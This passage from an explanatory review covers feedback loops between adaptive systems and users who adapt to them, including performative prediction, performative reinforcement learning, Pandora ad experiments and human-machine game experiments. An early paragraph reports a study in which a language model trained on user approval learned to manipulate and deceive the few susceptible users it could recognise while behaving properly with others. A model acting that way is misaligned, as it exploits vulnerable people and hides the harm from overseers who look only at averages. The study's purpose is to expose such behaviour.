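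Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find flaws in all of them. Some reward influence that the user may not want, while others restrict the system so much that in many settings it may do nothing. If users respond to a change by wanting new things, the optimal point has no definite meaning until someone decides whether to rely on the user's judgement from before the change or after it.

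Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a related problem in chatbots. They repeatedly trained a language model on approval ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward responses that were bad for them. The model learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from context and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a weakness in a small group, which an average over all users would barely reveal. The experiment doesn't show whether people's wants change, because the simulated users were programs with fixed ways of giving feedback.

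### One change in clicks with three explanations

On the redesigned panda site, searching for "panda" opens the article, which has a link to the pictures. Suppose the site has also started tailoring each person's results to their past clicks. Just after the redesign, 40 of every 100 people interested in pandas follow the link to the pictures, but three months later 20 do.

Perhaps the other 20 have learned to type "panda pictures". Perhaps they would still like to see the pictures, but hold back because they expect a click to fill their later results with photographs. Or perhaps they have landed on the article so often that they now prefer reading. The count of clicks on the link is the same in every case, so the operator needs further observations:

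| Observation, per 100 people | Learning | Strategy | Changed wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "panda pictures" | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks on the link after a promise that the session will not affect later results | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| People who choose the pictures when a page offers both side by side, with the same promise | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The searches are already in the log, but the other two observations require an experiment on a random group of users, and they work only if people believe the promise. Together, the three observations can also show how many people responded in each way. If 10 people have learned the new query, 6 are holding back and 4 have changed their minds, the three rows will be 10, 26 and 36.

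Google's comparison of long-exposed and newly exposed people could confirm that three months with the site caused the drop, but not which explanation is right, because the drop would be 20 clicks under each. Even when people choose between pictures and article, clicks alone cannot show whether they acquired a taste for reading about pandas or discovered one they already had.

### Slow, uneven and incomplete adaptation

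An experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, shows that real users can fall far short of the full adaptation that Li and colleagues assume. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from 2014 to 2016. The groups combined three, four or six interruptions an hour with one, one and a half or two advertisements per interruption, and each listener stayed in the same group throughout.

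More advertisements led people to listen for fewer hours and on fewer days, and made them less likely to listen at all in the final month. The long-run response was three times as large as a month-long test would have found. An operator that re-tuned its system every month would therefore measure only about a third of the eventual response. Goli and colleagues suggest that the response builds slowly because people need time to notice a subtle change and to adjust their listening habits, though the experiment doesn't test these explanations separately.

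Different responses also settle at different speeds. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening took more than a year to stabilise, while subscriptions to the paid service took less than six months. No single waiting time between rounds suits both measures, and if a system changes every few weeks, users may never finish adapting to one version before the next replaces it.

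A log collected while people are still adapting to a change records the behaviour of users who have learned only part of the new system. Inverse reinforcement learning can then treat behaviour caused by confusion as evidence of preference. At msn.com, for example, clicks from the first days after the change would have raised the estimated reward of the Mail app while people were failing to find their email.

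People also differ in how they respond. At Pandora, some listeners put up with more advertisements, some paid to avoid them and some left. Older listeners were as likely to pay as to stop listening (Price, 2018, *Older listeners are as likely to pay to avoid ads*). When Goli and colleagues analysed the data without using the random assignment, more advertisements appeared to reduce subscriptions, but the experiment showed an increase.

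Leaving is especially harmful to the loop because people who leave a site are missing from its next log. Suppose that 10 of the 40 picture-seekers on the original panda site leave. The log now contains 60 article sessions for every 30 picture sessions, and the maximum-entropy estimate of the article's weight rises from 0.41 to 0.69 above that of the pictures, even though nobody's reward has changed. A designer who relies on the new estimate has more reason to favour the article, and the remaining picture-seekers may then have more reason to leave.

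## When repeated rounds converge

In the simplest version of the loop, the designer knows the user's reward exactly and shares it, and the two sides take turns to make the best change available to them. The value of the system can then never fall. Let $V(T,\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a user with policy $\pi$ on a system with transition rule $T$. Over one round,

$$V(T_k,\pi_k) \;\le\; V(T_{k+1},\pi_k) \;\le\; V(T_{k+1},\pi_{k+1}).$$

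The first inequality holds because the designer picks the best permitted transition rule for the user's current policy and could have kept the old rule. The second holds because the user picks the best policy for the new system and could have kept the old one. On the panda site, these two steps raised the average reward from 0.81 to 0.864 and then to 0.9.

The value also has a ceiling if $\gamma$ is below 1. When no page has a reward above $r_{\max}$, the total cannot exceed $r_{\max}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a maximum reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Because the value never falls and cannot pass this ceiling, it must converge. With finitely many pages and actions, the value stops rising after a finite number of rounds, because each side always has a deterministic best choice and there are only finitely many combinations of these.

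This is a weaker result than the unique optimum that Li and colleagues claimed for their alternation in 2018. The argument doesn't show that the value converges to the best possible value, and the user policy and the transition rule may keep changing after the value settles. For example, if two queries open equally good pages, a user can switch between them every round, which changes the log but not the value.

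The argument also depends on the two sides taking turns. Suppose a page has two buttons, only one of which can open the pictures. The left button opens them, but the user clicks the right one. If the designer moves the pictures to the right button while the user learns to click the left, the user misses them again, and this can repeat forever. If either side waits while the other changes, the user finds the pictures after one change, but in practice operators may not wait.

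The argument also doesn't hold when the designer has to re-estimate the reward in every round. The designer's change then raises the value under the current estimate, but the true value can fall if that estimate is poor, as happened in some of Li and colleagues' runs with neural networks.

Even when the reward is known, a redesign can lower the average reward if the user also likes variety, as Li and colleagues' simulated "optimal" users in effect do. Suppose a page has two links with rewards of 3 and 0, and a user chooses each link with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. She picks the better link 95 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 2.86. The designer then raises the poorer link's reward from 0 to 1, which would increase the average to 2.91 if her habits stayed the same. But she now picks the better link only 88 per cent of the time, so the average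 falls to 2.76, below where it started. She is still better off by her own standard, which counts variety as well as reward. If the designer counted variety in the same way, both would again be maximising the same quantity, and it could not fall.

### The retraining theorem

The general theory of such loops does not require a shared objective. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

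In their framework, the designer chooses settings $x$, a list of numbers, and users respond with data $z$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(x)$. A loss $\ell(z;x)$ measures how badly the settings fit the data. Retraining means finding the best settings for the data that the previous settings produced:

$$x_{t+1} = G(x_t) = \arg\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(x_t)}\, \ell(z;x).$$

At a stable point, $G(x) = x$, so retraining returns the settings already in use. Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers:

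- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly users respond. If the settings move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by the average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If either the settings or the data move by one unit, the slope changes by at most $\beta$.
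- The strong convexity $\alpha$ is the least curvature of the loss. For every unit the settings move, the slope rises by at least $\alpha$, so the loss is bowl-shaped and has a single lowest point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon < \alpha/\beta$, there is exactly one stable point $x^*$, and retraining converges to it from any start:

$$\lVert x_t - x^* \rVert \;\le\; \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{t} \lVert x_0 - x^* \rVert.$$

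The distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, which is a geometric rate (optimisation researchers call it "linear").

To see why, take two systems with settings $x$ and $y$. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert x-y\rVert$. At $G(y)$, the best settings for the data from $y$, the average slope of the loss is zero. On the data from $x$, the slope at the same point is therefore at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert x-y\rVert$. Since the slope changes by at least $\alpha$ per unit of distance, $G(x)$, the best settings for the data from $x$, is within $(\varepsilon\beta/\alpha)\lVert x-y\rVert$ of $G(y)$. When $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ is below 1, each retraining brings any two systems closer together. $G$ is then a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it.

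The theorem gives the speed of convergence in rounds, and a round can be long. If the factor is 0.2, three rounds remove 99 per cent of the initial distance. If it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 44 rounds, or 22 years if the operator waits six months each round for its users to settle.

The theorem also assumes that the same settings always produce the same distribution of data. This rules out users whose tastes drift for reasons other than the settings, and users who remember earlier versions of the system.

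### A site with one setting

A small example makes the threshold visible. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use a single number $x$, a response $z = 1 + \varepsilon x$ and the loss $-\beta z x + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}x^2$. One can think of $x$ as how far a site promotes pictures above a neutral level (or below it, if $x$ is negative) and of $z$ as the demand for pictures in its log. The best setting for a given $z$ is $(\beta/\alpha)z$. With $\beta/\alpha = 2$, retraining gives

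$$x' = 2(1+\varepsilon x),$$

and the threshold for $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the setting moves from 0 to 2, 2.4 and 2.48, approaching 2.5. Its distance from 2.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.2 per round, as the theorem predicts. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the setting moves from 0 to 2, 4.4 and 7.28, and grows without limit. The site promotes pictures, people click on more of them, and retraining on those clicks makes the site promote pictures even more. A stable point still exists at $-10$, but each retraining increases the setting's distance from it by 20 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the setting rises by 2 every round and there is no stable point.

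Li and colleagues advise designers to make gradual changes. Whether this helps the loop converge depends on the direction in which users respond. The table shows the first three rounds, starting from 0, when the designer moves all the way to the new best setting each time and when the designer moves only halfway. The last row describes users who tire of pictures as the site shows more of them.

| Users' response | Whole change | Half the change |
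|---|---|---|
| $z = 1 + 0.1x$ | 2, 2.4, 2.48; converges to 2.5 | 1, 1.6, 1.96; converges to 2.5 |
| $z = 1 + 0.6x$ | 2, 4.4, 7.28; diverges | 1, 2.1, 3.31; diverges |
| $z = 1 - 0.6x$ | 2, −0.4, 2.48; swings ever wider | 1, 0.9, 0.91; converges to 0.909 |

Smaller steps stop the overshooting in the last row, but they only slow the growth in the middle one. A half-way change here is the same as one step of gradient descent, which moves the settings part of the way down the slope of the loss instead of straight to the lowest point. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that $\alpha/\beta$ is the threshold for gradient descent too. Below it, a suitable step size always leads to the stable point. Above it, some cases, such as the middle row, diverge for every constant step size. The last row converges even though it is above the threshold, because the threshold is set by the worst case, and a response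 that counteracts the change is not the worst case for small steps.

### Loops that never settle

The theorem needs all of its conditions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss $\beta z x$, where $x$ must lie between −1 and 1 and users respond with $z = \varepsilon x$. This loss is a straight line in $x$, with no curvature, so the best setting is always at one end of the range. Once retraining reaches 1, it alternates between −1 and 1 for ever. This happens however small $\varepsilon$ is, so retraining can fail to settle even when users hardly react. In another of their examples, the loss is strongly convex but has a sharp kink, and retraining swings between 2 and −5 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

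A response that jumps has no finite sensitivity. Suppose an app predicts how full a café will be, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and retrains by minimising the squared error. Everyone comes if the prediction is below ½, and nobody comes otherwise. Starting from 0, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0. No stable point exists, because every prediction brings about an outcome that contradicts it. The prediction with the smallest error is ½, and it is always off by ½.

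The app does better if it retrains on the pooled data from all past rounds. Its prediction is then the average of all outcomes so far, which runs 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, ³⁄₇ and approaches ½. ½ is still not a stable point in the theorem's sense, because if the app kept predicting ½, the café would be empty every time and the app would have to retrain. But it is the best single prediction for the whole history.

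This weaker, averaged kind of stability does not require users to respond weakly. If the loss is convex with limited slope and the range of settings is limited, gradient descent with shrinking steps does almost as well on average as the best fixed setting chosen in hindsight. This is a standard result about online algorithms, which update as the data come in, and it holds even when the data come from users who react to the algorithm. If the operator then gives each visitor a randomly chosen past version, and people respond only to the version they see, no single replacement would fit the pooled data much better. This applies to the mixture of versions, and any one of them used on its own may still need retraining.

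### What simulations and limited data add

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation where a bank predicts which of 18,357 loan applicants will default. The applicants' records are real, but the simulation generates their reactions to the bank's model. Each applicant can alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look like a safer borrower, and a larger $\varepsilon$ makes this easier. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of $\varepsilon$ and diverged for large ones.

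Of the tested values of $\varepsilon$, only 0.01 met the theorem's condition. Perdomo and colleagues had a stricter condition for gradient descent at the time, and none of the tested values met it, but those runs also converged when $\varepsilon$ was small. An operator's loop may therefore still converge even if the system fails the condition.

The theorem assumes the designer sees the whole distribution of data in each round. With a limited log, Perdomo and colleagues show convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the stable point, and the number of records required grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each record. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by analysing gradient descent on single records. They compare "greedy" deployment, which releases a new version after every record, with "lazy" deployment, which collects more and more records between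 releases.

Greedy and lazy deployment both converge below the threshold, but lazy deployment needs far fewer releases. To bring the expected squared distance from the stable point down to 0.0001, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 releases. Lazy deployment needs on the order of 100 if the number of records per release grows with the square of the release number, though it uses more data in total. Fewer releases also mean fewer new versions for users to learn.

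In experiments, greedy deployment did better when users responded weakly, and lazy deployment did better when they responded strongly. On the loan data, lazy deployment was much better at $\varepsilon = 100$, which is far above the threshold of about 0.011, so the theory gives no guarantee for either method.

### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory from prediction models, which make one choice per person, to interactive systems, which make a series of choices. The learner corresponds to the site, and the environment to its users. When the learner changes its policy, the environment's transition probabilities and the reward may both change. The sensitivities $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_r$ limit how much the transition probabilities and the reward, respectively, change per unit change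 in the learner's occupancy measure.

The expected reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure $d$, with no curvature. This is the problem from the example that jumps between 1 and −1, and Mandal and colleagues solve it by adding a penalty. In each round, the learner maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_t(s,a) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d\rVert_2^2$$

over all occupancy measures that are possible in the current environment. The penalty supplies the missing curvature, with $\lambda$ in the role of $\alpha$. It is lowest when visits are spread evenly over all pairs of state and action.

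A similar penalty would make the setting converge on the site with one setting, because it slightly changes what the designer optimises. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, a quadratic penalty on $x$ that raises $\alpha$ by 60 per cent reduces the multiplier from 2 to 1.25. The setting then goes to 1.25, 2.19 and 2.89, and converges to 5.

Reinforcement learning has a further complication. When users change their behaviour, the set of possible occupancy measures changes too, so the contraction argument does not carry over directly. Mandal and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, which attaches a price to each state and allows any combination of prices. They show that similar environments lead to similar prices, and then translate the prices back into occupancy measures. With $S$ states, retraining converges to a stable point of the penalised problem if

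$$\lambda \;>\; \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

A small site with 16 pages and four user actions on each has 64 states. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.001, the required penalty weight is about $2 \times 10^7$, so the reward would have almost no effect on the learned policy. If the learner can choose among four next pages in each state, there are 256 state-action pairs, and an even spread gives each an occupancy of 0.039. Moving 0.001 from one pair to another would add about 20 to the penalty and gain at most 0.001 in reward, if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

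Mandal and colleagues also show that, with a suitable penalty, the resulting policy earns close to the highest unpenalised reward possible in the environment it creates. But the shortfall their guarantee allows grows with $S^{3/2}(\varepsilon_r + S\varepsilon_p)/(1-\gamma)^6$. For the small site, this expression is about 33 million before any constant, while the total reward can't exceed 10, so the guarantee is informative only for users who hardly react.

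The paper's own simulation needed far less. In it, several agents jointly steer a figure through a grid towards a goal. One agent, the learner, proposes each move, and the others can override it by majority. The others see a distorted version of the grid, so some of their interventions are unnecessary or harmful. They respond to the learner's policy by favouring moves that look better to them, and a parameter sets how strongly they favour those moves.

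With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, retraining converged when this sharpness was 5 but not when it was 200. At a sharpness of 10, it converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough, and larger values sped up convergence. The theorem guarantees convergence at $\lambda = 1$ only if both sensitivities are below about five in a million, even in a world with a single state. The other agents presumably reacted more strongly than that. The simulation therefore supports the qualitative prediction that smoother responses and larger penalties help, but the formula greatly overstates how large the penalty has to be.

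When data are limited, the log also has to cover the states and actions that the next policy would use, because the learner sees only the trajectories that its current policy produces. If the next policy would visit some state-action pair up to $B$ times as often as it appears in the log, the number of records required in Mandal and colleagues' analysis grows with $B^2$. When recorded trajectories are all alike, $B$ can become very large, or infinite if the next policy relies on a page that nobody has visited.

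### Users who adapt gradually

These results all assume that users respond fully to each version before the designer retrains. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the environment in each period depends on the current policy and the previous environment. One parameter, here called $\kappa$, limits how strongly the previous environment affects the current one, and another, $\iota$, limits how strongly the policy does. If $\kappa$ is below 1, users' behaviour eventually settles as long as the designer keeps the policy fixed.

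The designer can retrain in every period, or keep each version for several periods and then retrain on only the latest data. Rank and colleagues prove that both schedules converge if the penalty is large enough. Waiting reduces the number of retrainings, and it allows a smaller penalty when users respond weakly to the system but stick closely to their old habits. But the wait can be long. If 90 per cent of the past carries over from one period to the next, the influence of the old behaviour takes 44 periods to fall to 1 per cent, compared with seven periods if 50 per cent carries over.

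Rank and colleagues propose a third schedule, mixed delayed repeated retraining, which also waits but combines data from all the periods since the last change, taking more from recent ones. This suits users whose habits change slowly, because their behaviour a few periods ago still resembles their behaviour now.

Rank and colleagues compared the schedules in a similar grid world, where the agent that overrides the learner blends its new response with its previous policy. The mixed schedule settled fastest whether the new response had a weight of 0.5 or 0.15, even though it retrained only every third period. They judged settling by the distance to the average of the last ten occupancy measures in the same run. This is good evidence that the runs settled, but weaker evidence that they settled at a stable point.

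On the site with one setting, users who adapt slowly have much the same effect as a cautious designer. Suppose people's habits move only a quarter of the way each round towards what the current setting would eventually produce. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the site still converges to 2.5, but the remaining distance is multiplied by 0.8 each round instead of 0.2. Users who tire of pictures no longer cause widening swings at a strength of 0.6. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ in the other direction, the site still diverges, but the first three settings are 2, 2.6 and 3.23 instead of 2, 4.4 and 7.28. An operator who watched only these rounds could easily mistake the slow growth for steady improvement.

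## Where the loop comes to rest and why it may stop improving

Suppose a museum's website can present its collection through menus (layout A) or a search box (layout B). Visitors can get used to browsing (habit A) or to typing what they want (habit B). Each layout includes a poor version of the other's tool, so visitors whose habit doesn't match the layout still get something out of a visit. The table shows the value of a visit, which is the same for the designer and the visitors.

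| | Habit A: browsing | Habit B: typing |
|---|---|---|
| Layout A: menus | 5 | 1 |
| Layout B: search box | 2 | 8 |

The site starts with menus and visitors browse, which gives a value of 5. If the designer switches to the search box while visitors keep browsing, the value falls to 2. If visitors start typing while the site keeps its menus, it falls to 1. Both sides would prefer the 8 they would get by switching together, but neither gains by switching alone, so the loop stays at 5. When both sides share an objective, the value never falls from one round to the next, but it can stop rising well below the best result.

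A designer who foresees that visitors will learn to type installs the search box, because it will then be worth 8 per visit, compared with 5 for the menus. If the designer optimises for visitors' current behaviour instead, the search box is worth only 2, so the menus stay in every round. A short A/B test leads to the same mistake, because the people who receive the search box will still be browsing when the test ends. After the switch, each visit is worth 3 less than before until visitors learn to type, and 3 more afterwards. If everyone takes four months to learn, the museum breaks even eight months after the switch.

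The loop can also move from the menus to the search box without any foresight if enough visitors already type. When a share $q$ of visitors types, the menus are worth $5-4q$ and the search box $2+6q$, so the designer will switch once $q$ passes 30 per cent. Visitors do better by typing once they meet the search box on more than 40 per cent of their visits.

### Stable and optimal points

Menus with browsing visitors are a stable point, and so is the search box with typing visitors. Only the search box is also the optimal point. In the notation of the retraining theorem, Perdomo and colleagues define the two as

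$$x_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_x \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(x_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;x), \qquad x_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\min_x \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(x)}\,\ell(z;x).$$

The designer can check for a stable point by comparing settings on the same fixed data, but finding the optimal point requires comparing each setting on the data it would produce.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the effect of any change into two parts. "Learning" is the gain on people's present behaviour, and "steering" is the further gain from the way their behaviour changes. For the museum's switch to a search box, the split is

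$$8-5 = \underbrace{(2-5)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{(8-2)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

Retraining accounts only for the −3. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data an operator collects there never contradict the choice of system. The operator can easily check stability by finding the best system for the current data and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Optimality is harder to establish, since current data generally don't show how people would behave with another system.

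The stable and optimal points can differ even when there is only one stable point. On the site with one setting, with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, retraining converges to 2.5. The optimal setting is 3.33, because promoting pictures more also raises demand for them, from 1.25 to 1.33. The average loss is −3.33 at the optimal setting and −3.13 at the stable one. For users who tire of pictures ($z = 1-0.6x$), retraining overshoots, converging to 0.91 when the optimal setting is 0.59.

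"Optimal" here means that it minimises the site's own loss. At 3.33, part of the site's gain comes from making people want more pictures, which benefits them only if their new wants are the right standard for judging benefit.

Mandal and colleagues give an even simpler example, with one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the learner plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, the rewards are

$$r(a) = \tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta, \qquad r(b) = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta,$$

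with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and ¼. Playing $a$ makes $b$ more rewarding, much as an occasional unfamiliar song might make a listener enjoy the familiar ones more. Whenever $\theta$ is above zero, $b$ pays better than $a$, so retraining drops $a$ altogether. The stable policy therefore always plays $b$ and earns ½ per step. The average reward for any $\theta$ is $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta - 2\varepsilon\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = ¼$, where it equals $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$. The gain is small, at most about 6 per cent, but retraining would not keep it even if the learner started there. At the optimal point $b$ earns $\varepsilon/2$ more than $a$, so a designer who trusts the latest data would stop playing $a$.

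In this example, the penalty that Mandal and colleagues add to make retraining converge can also help. With a weight of $\lambda = 2\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, retraining from $\theta=0$ goes to ½, then ¼, then ⅜, and converges to ⅓, where the average reward is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/9$. With the far larger weight that their theorem requires, $\theta$ ends up close to ½ and nearly all of the gain disappears.

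### Searching for the optimal point

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents a method meant to find the optimal point directly. The learner tries small changes and measures each one after the environment has responded, instead of looking for the policy that would be best in the present environment.

In each round, the learner picks a random direction $u$ and deploys two slightly different versions of its policy, $\pi+\delta u$ and $\pi-\delta u$. The difference between their measured values shows how the value changes in that direction, including the effect of users' response. The learner averages over many directions to estimate the slope, then moves part of the way towards the policy that the slope favours most. Chen and Huang call this a zeroth-order Frank–Wolfe algorithm. "Zeroth-order" means that it needs only measured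 values and no formula for how users respond.

Their guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The transition probabilities and rewards change only by a limited amount when the policy changes.
- They also change smoothly, without kinks or jumps.
- Every state receives at least some minimum share of the visits under every policy.
- The learner receives a bonus for keeping its policy random (an entropy bonus), and the bonus is strong enough to outweigh the effect of users' response.

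Together, these assumptions ensure that the value has no lower peaks where the method could get stuck. The museum site violates them because its visitors switch habits abruptly. If the designer shows the search box on a small share of visits, people keep browsing and the average value falls, from 5 with menus alone to 3.8 when the share reaches 40 per cent. The slope therefore points back to menus alone, so the method would stay there.

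The last assumption is also very demanding, because a larger bonus also magnifies the effect of users' response. When people respond strongly, no bonus is large enough. For a small site with 64 states, four possible next pages and $\gamma=0.9$, Chen and Huang's formula can be satisfied only if the sensitivity of the transition probabilities is below about 2.5 billionths. If the assumption fails, they still guarantee a result near the optimum, but the gap they allow grows with the number of states and the size of the shortfall.

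The method also needs a lot of data. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the number of policies to evaluate grows with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. Ignoring constants as well, an error of 0.1 requires on the order of 10,000 evaluations, in 100 rounds of 100. An operator who tested all 100 policies in a round at once on separate groups, and gave people a month to adapt to each, would need about eight years. A smaller permitted error also requires each evaluation to be more accurate, which takes more sessions.

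Chen and Huang tested the method only in simulation, where it reached higher values than repeated retraining, both with and without the entropy bonus. They present it as the first method to reach the optimal point in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The theoretical result is useful, but an operator with real users would need a less demanding way to predict their response.

One alternative is to model how people learn, as *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis et al., 2017) does. In its model, a person starts with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and adapts only partly to the robot. The robot uses the model to decide when to take actions that reveal its capabilities. Showing the search box to visitors who still browse would be an action of this kind. It would make results worse at first but better once people have learned from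 it.

### Four outcomes of the same game

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested how a machine's way of adapting changes where it and a person end up. Each person moved a cursor sideways to keep a black bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, $h$, and on a number, $m$, that the machine chose and the person could not see. The machine had its own cost function, neither the same as the person's nor its opposite. Three experiments, with 20 different people in each, used the same cost functions and screen and differed only in how the machine adapted. The figures below come from the preprint, and the paper was published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

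The table shows the four outcomes that the theory predicts, with costs calculated from the formulas in the preprint. Lower costs are better.

| Outcome | What it means | $h$, $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Each side's action is its best reply to the other's action | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | The person picks the best action knowing how the machine will reply | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
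| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | Each side correctly expects how the other reacts, and acts on that expectation | 0.276, 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium | The machine sets a rule for its replies so that the person's best choice produces the machine's best result | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine lowered its own cost by gradient descent at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, zero, it held its number at −0.2, and people's cursor positions differed significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium (P = 0.20). At the fastest speed, it copied the cursor immediately, and the positions differed significantly from the Nash equilibrium but not from the Stackelberg equilibrium (P = 0.49). *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also uses these two equilibria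 to model how the speed of an AI's adaptation affects the outcome.

At both extremes, Chasnov and colleagues in effect gave the machine a fixed rule, so the experiment mainly shows that people can find the best cursor position under such a rule. It also shows that fast adaptation by the machine benefits the person, who can lead a machine that follows immediately. Leading lowers the person's predicted cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's unchanged.

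The machine in the second experiment responded to the cursor position $h$ with $m = Lh$ plus a constant. It shifted the constant between paired trials to estimate how far the person moved in response, then chose the $L$ that would be best if the person kept responding in the same way. After ten such updates, the response rules of both sides did not differ significantly from the consistent equilibrium. The final cursor positions, however, lay between the Stackelberg equilibrium, where they had started, and the consistent one, and differed significantly from both (P = 0.02 for the consistent equilibrium). Chasnov and colleagues report a significant shift for response rules but not for actions.

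The machine did worse with a better model of the person, with its cost predicted to rise from 0.020 to 0.043. It had estimated how people reacted under its current rule, but had not accounted for how their reactions would change when it changed the rule. Designers who optimise for the user's current policy make the same error.

In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different values of $L$ in each pair of trials, compared its own costs, and moved $L$ in the better direction. Like Chen and Huang's method, this measures the result after the person has responded. It requires no estimate of the person's objective. The predicted end point is $L = 5/11$, where the machine moves 5/11 as far as the cursor. Moving the cursor either way from the centre then makes the bar grow, so people leave the cursor in the centre, where the machine's cost is lowest.

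People's final positions did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum (P = 0.07), and neither did the machine's costs, but the response rules did (P = 0.01). The evidence that play fully reached the optimum is weaker than it looks, because the published test statistics and effect sizes fit 10 data points rather than the stated 20. With 20 data points and the same average and spread, the remaining distance in people's positions would have been significant. Play clearly moved a long way towards the machine's optimum, though, and it did so again when Chasnov and colleagues changed the starting rule, the location of the optimum or the form of the costs.

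This result leaves the person worse off than at the human-led equilibrium, with their predicted cost rising from 0.080 to 0.096, but both sides do better than at the Nash equilibrium. Of the four outcomes, only the machine's optimum is efficient, meaning that no other pair of actions would lower one side's cost without raising the other's.

The experiments were unusually simple. Each side controlled a single number, a session lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and the bar showed people their cost at every moment. Users of a search engine have no such bar and may take months to notice what has changed.

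### Causes of a plateau

When results stop improving, the operator may be at an optimal point, a poorer stable point or neither. Results also level off in iterated training of language models from human feedback. A flat curve looks much the same whatever the cause, so the table lists six causes with a test for each.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The system is already the best one | Try very different systems on groups that have time to learn them | None of them does better |
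| Neither side can gain alone | Give a random group a different system and teach them to use it | The result falls at first or stays flat, then ends higher |
| The inferred objective is wrong | Give volunteers known goals and infer these goals from their behaviour | The estimate misses the goals |
| The data are no longer informative | Vary the system at random for a small group, then estimate the objective again | The new data change the estimate, while more of the usual data do not |
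| Limits on change bind | Loosen one limit and compute the best system again | The new solution uses the extra freedom and does better |
| The measure is saturated | Score the same sessions with a finer measure | The finer measure still shows improvement |

The saturated measure is the easiest cause to check because the operator can do it with the old logs. On the panda site, an operator who tracked only the share of successful searches would have seen 100 per cent throughout, while the average reward rose from 0.81 to 0.9.

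Binding limits are also fairly easy to detect, since the operator can recompute the solution before involving any users. The penalty on change in Li and colleagues' neural-network simulation was a limit of this kind. Other limits are physical. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* predicts that person and machine stop improving together as the information passing between them approaches the capacity of the recording channel. More rounds would not help such a system, but a better sensor might. A levelling learning curve alone would not confirm this theoretical prediction, because the other causes produce the same curve.

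It takes longer to tell the best system from a trap like the museum's menus. Both pass the check for stability, so the operator has to try something that looks worse on current data and wait for people to learn it. The search box would lose any test that ended before visitors began to type. A long series of failed alternatives makes it more likely that the present system is the best but can't prove it, because the operator can't test every possible system.

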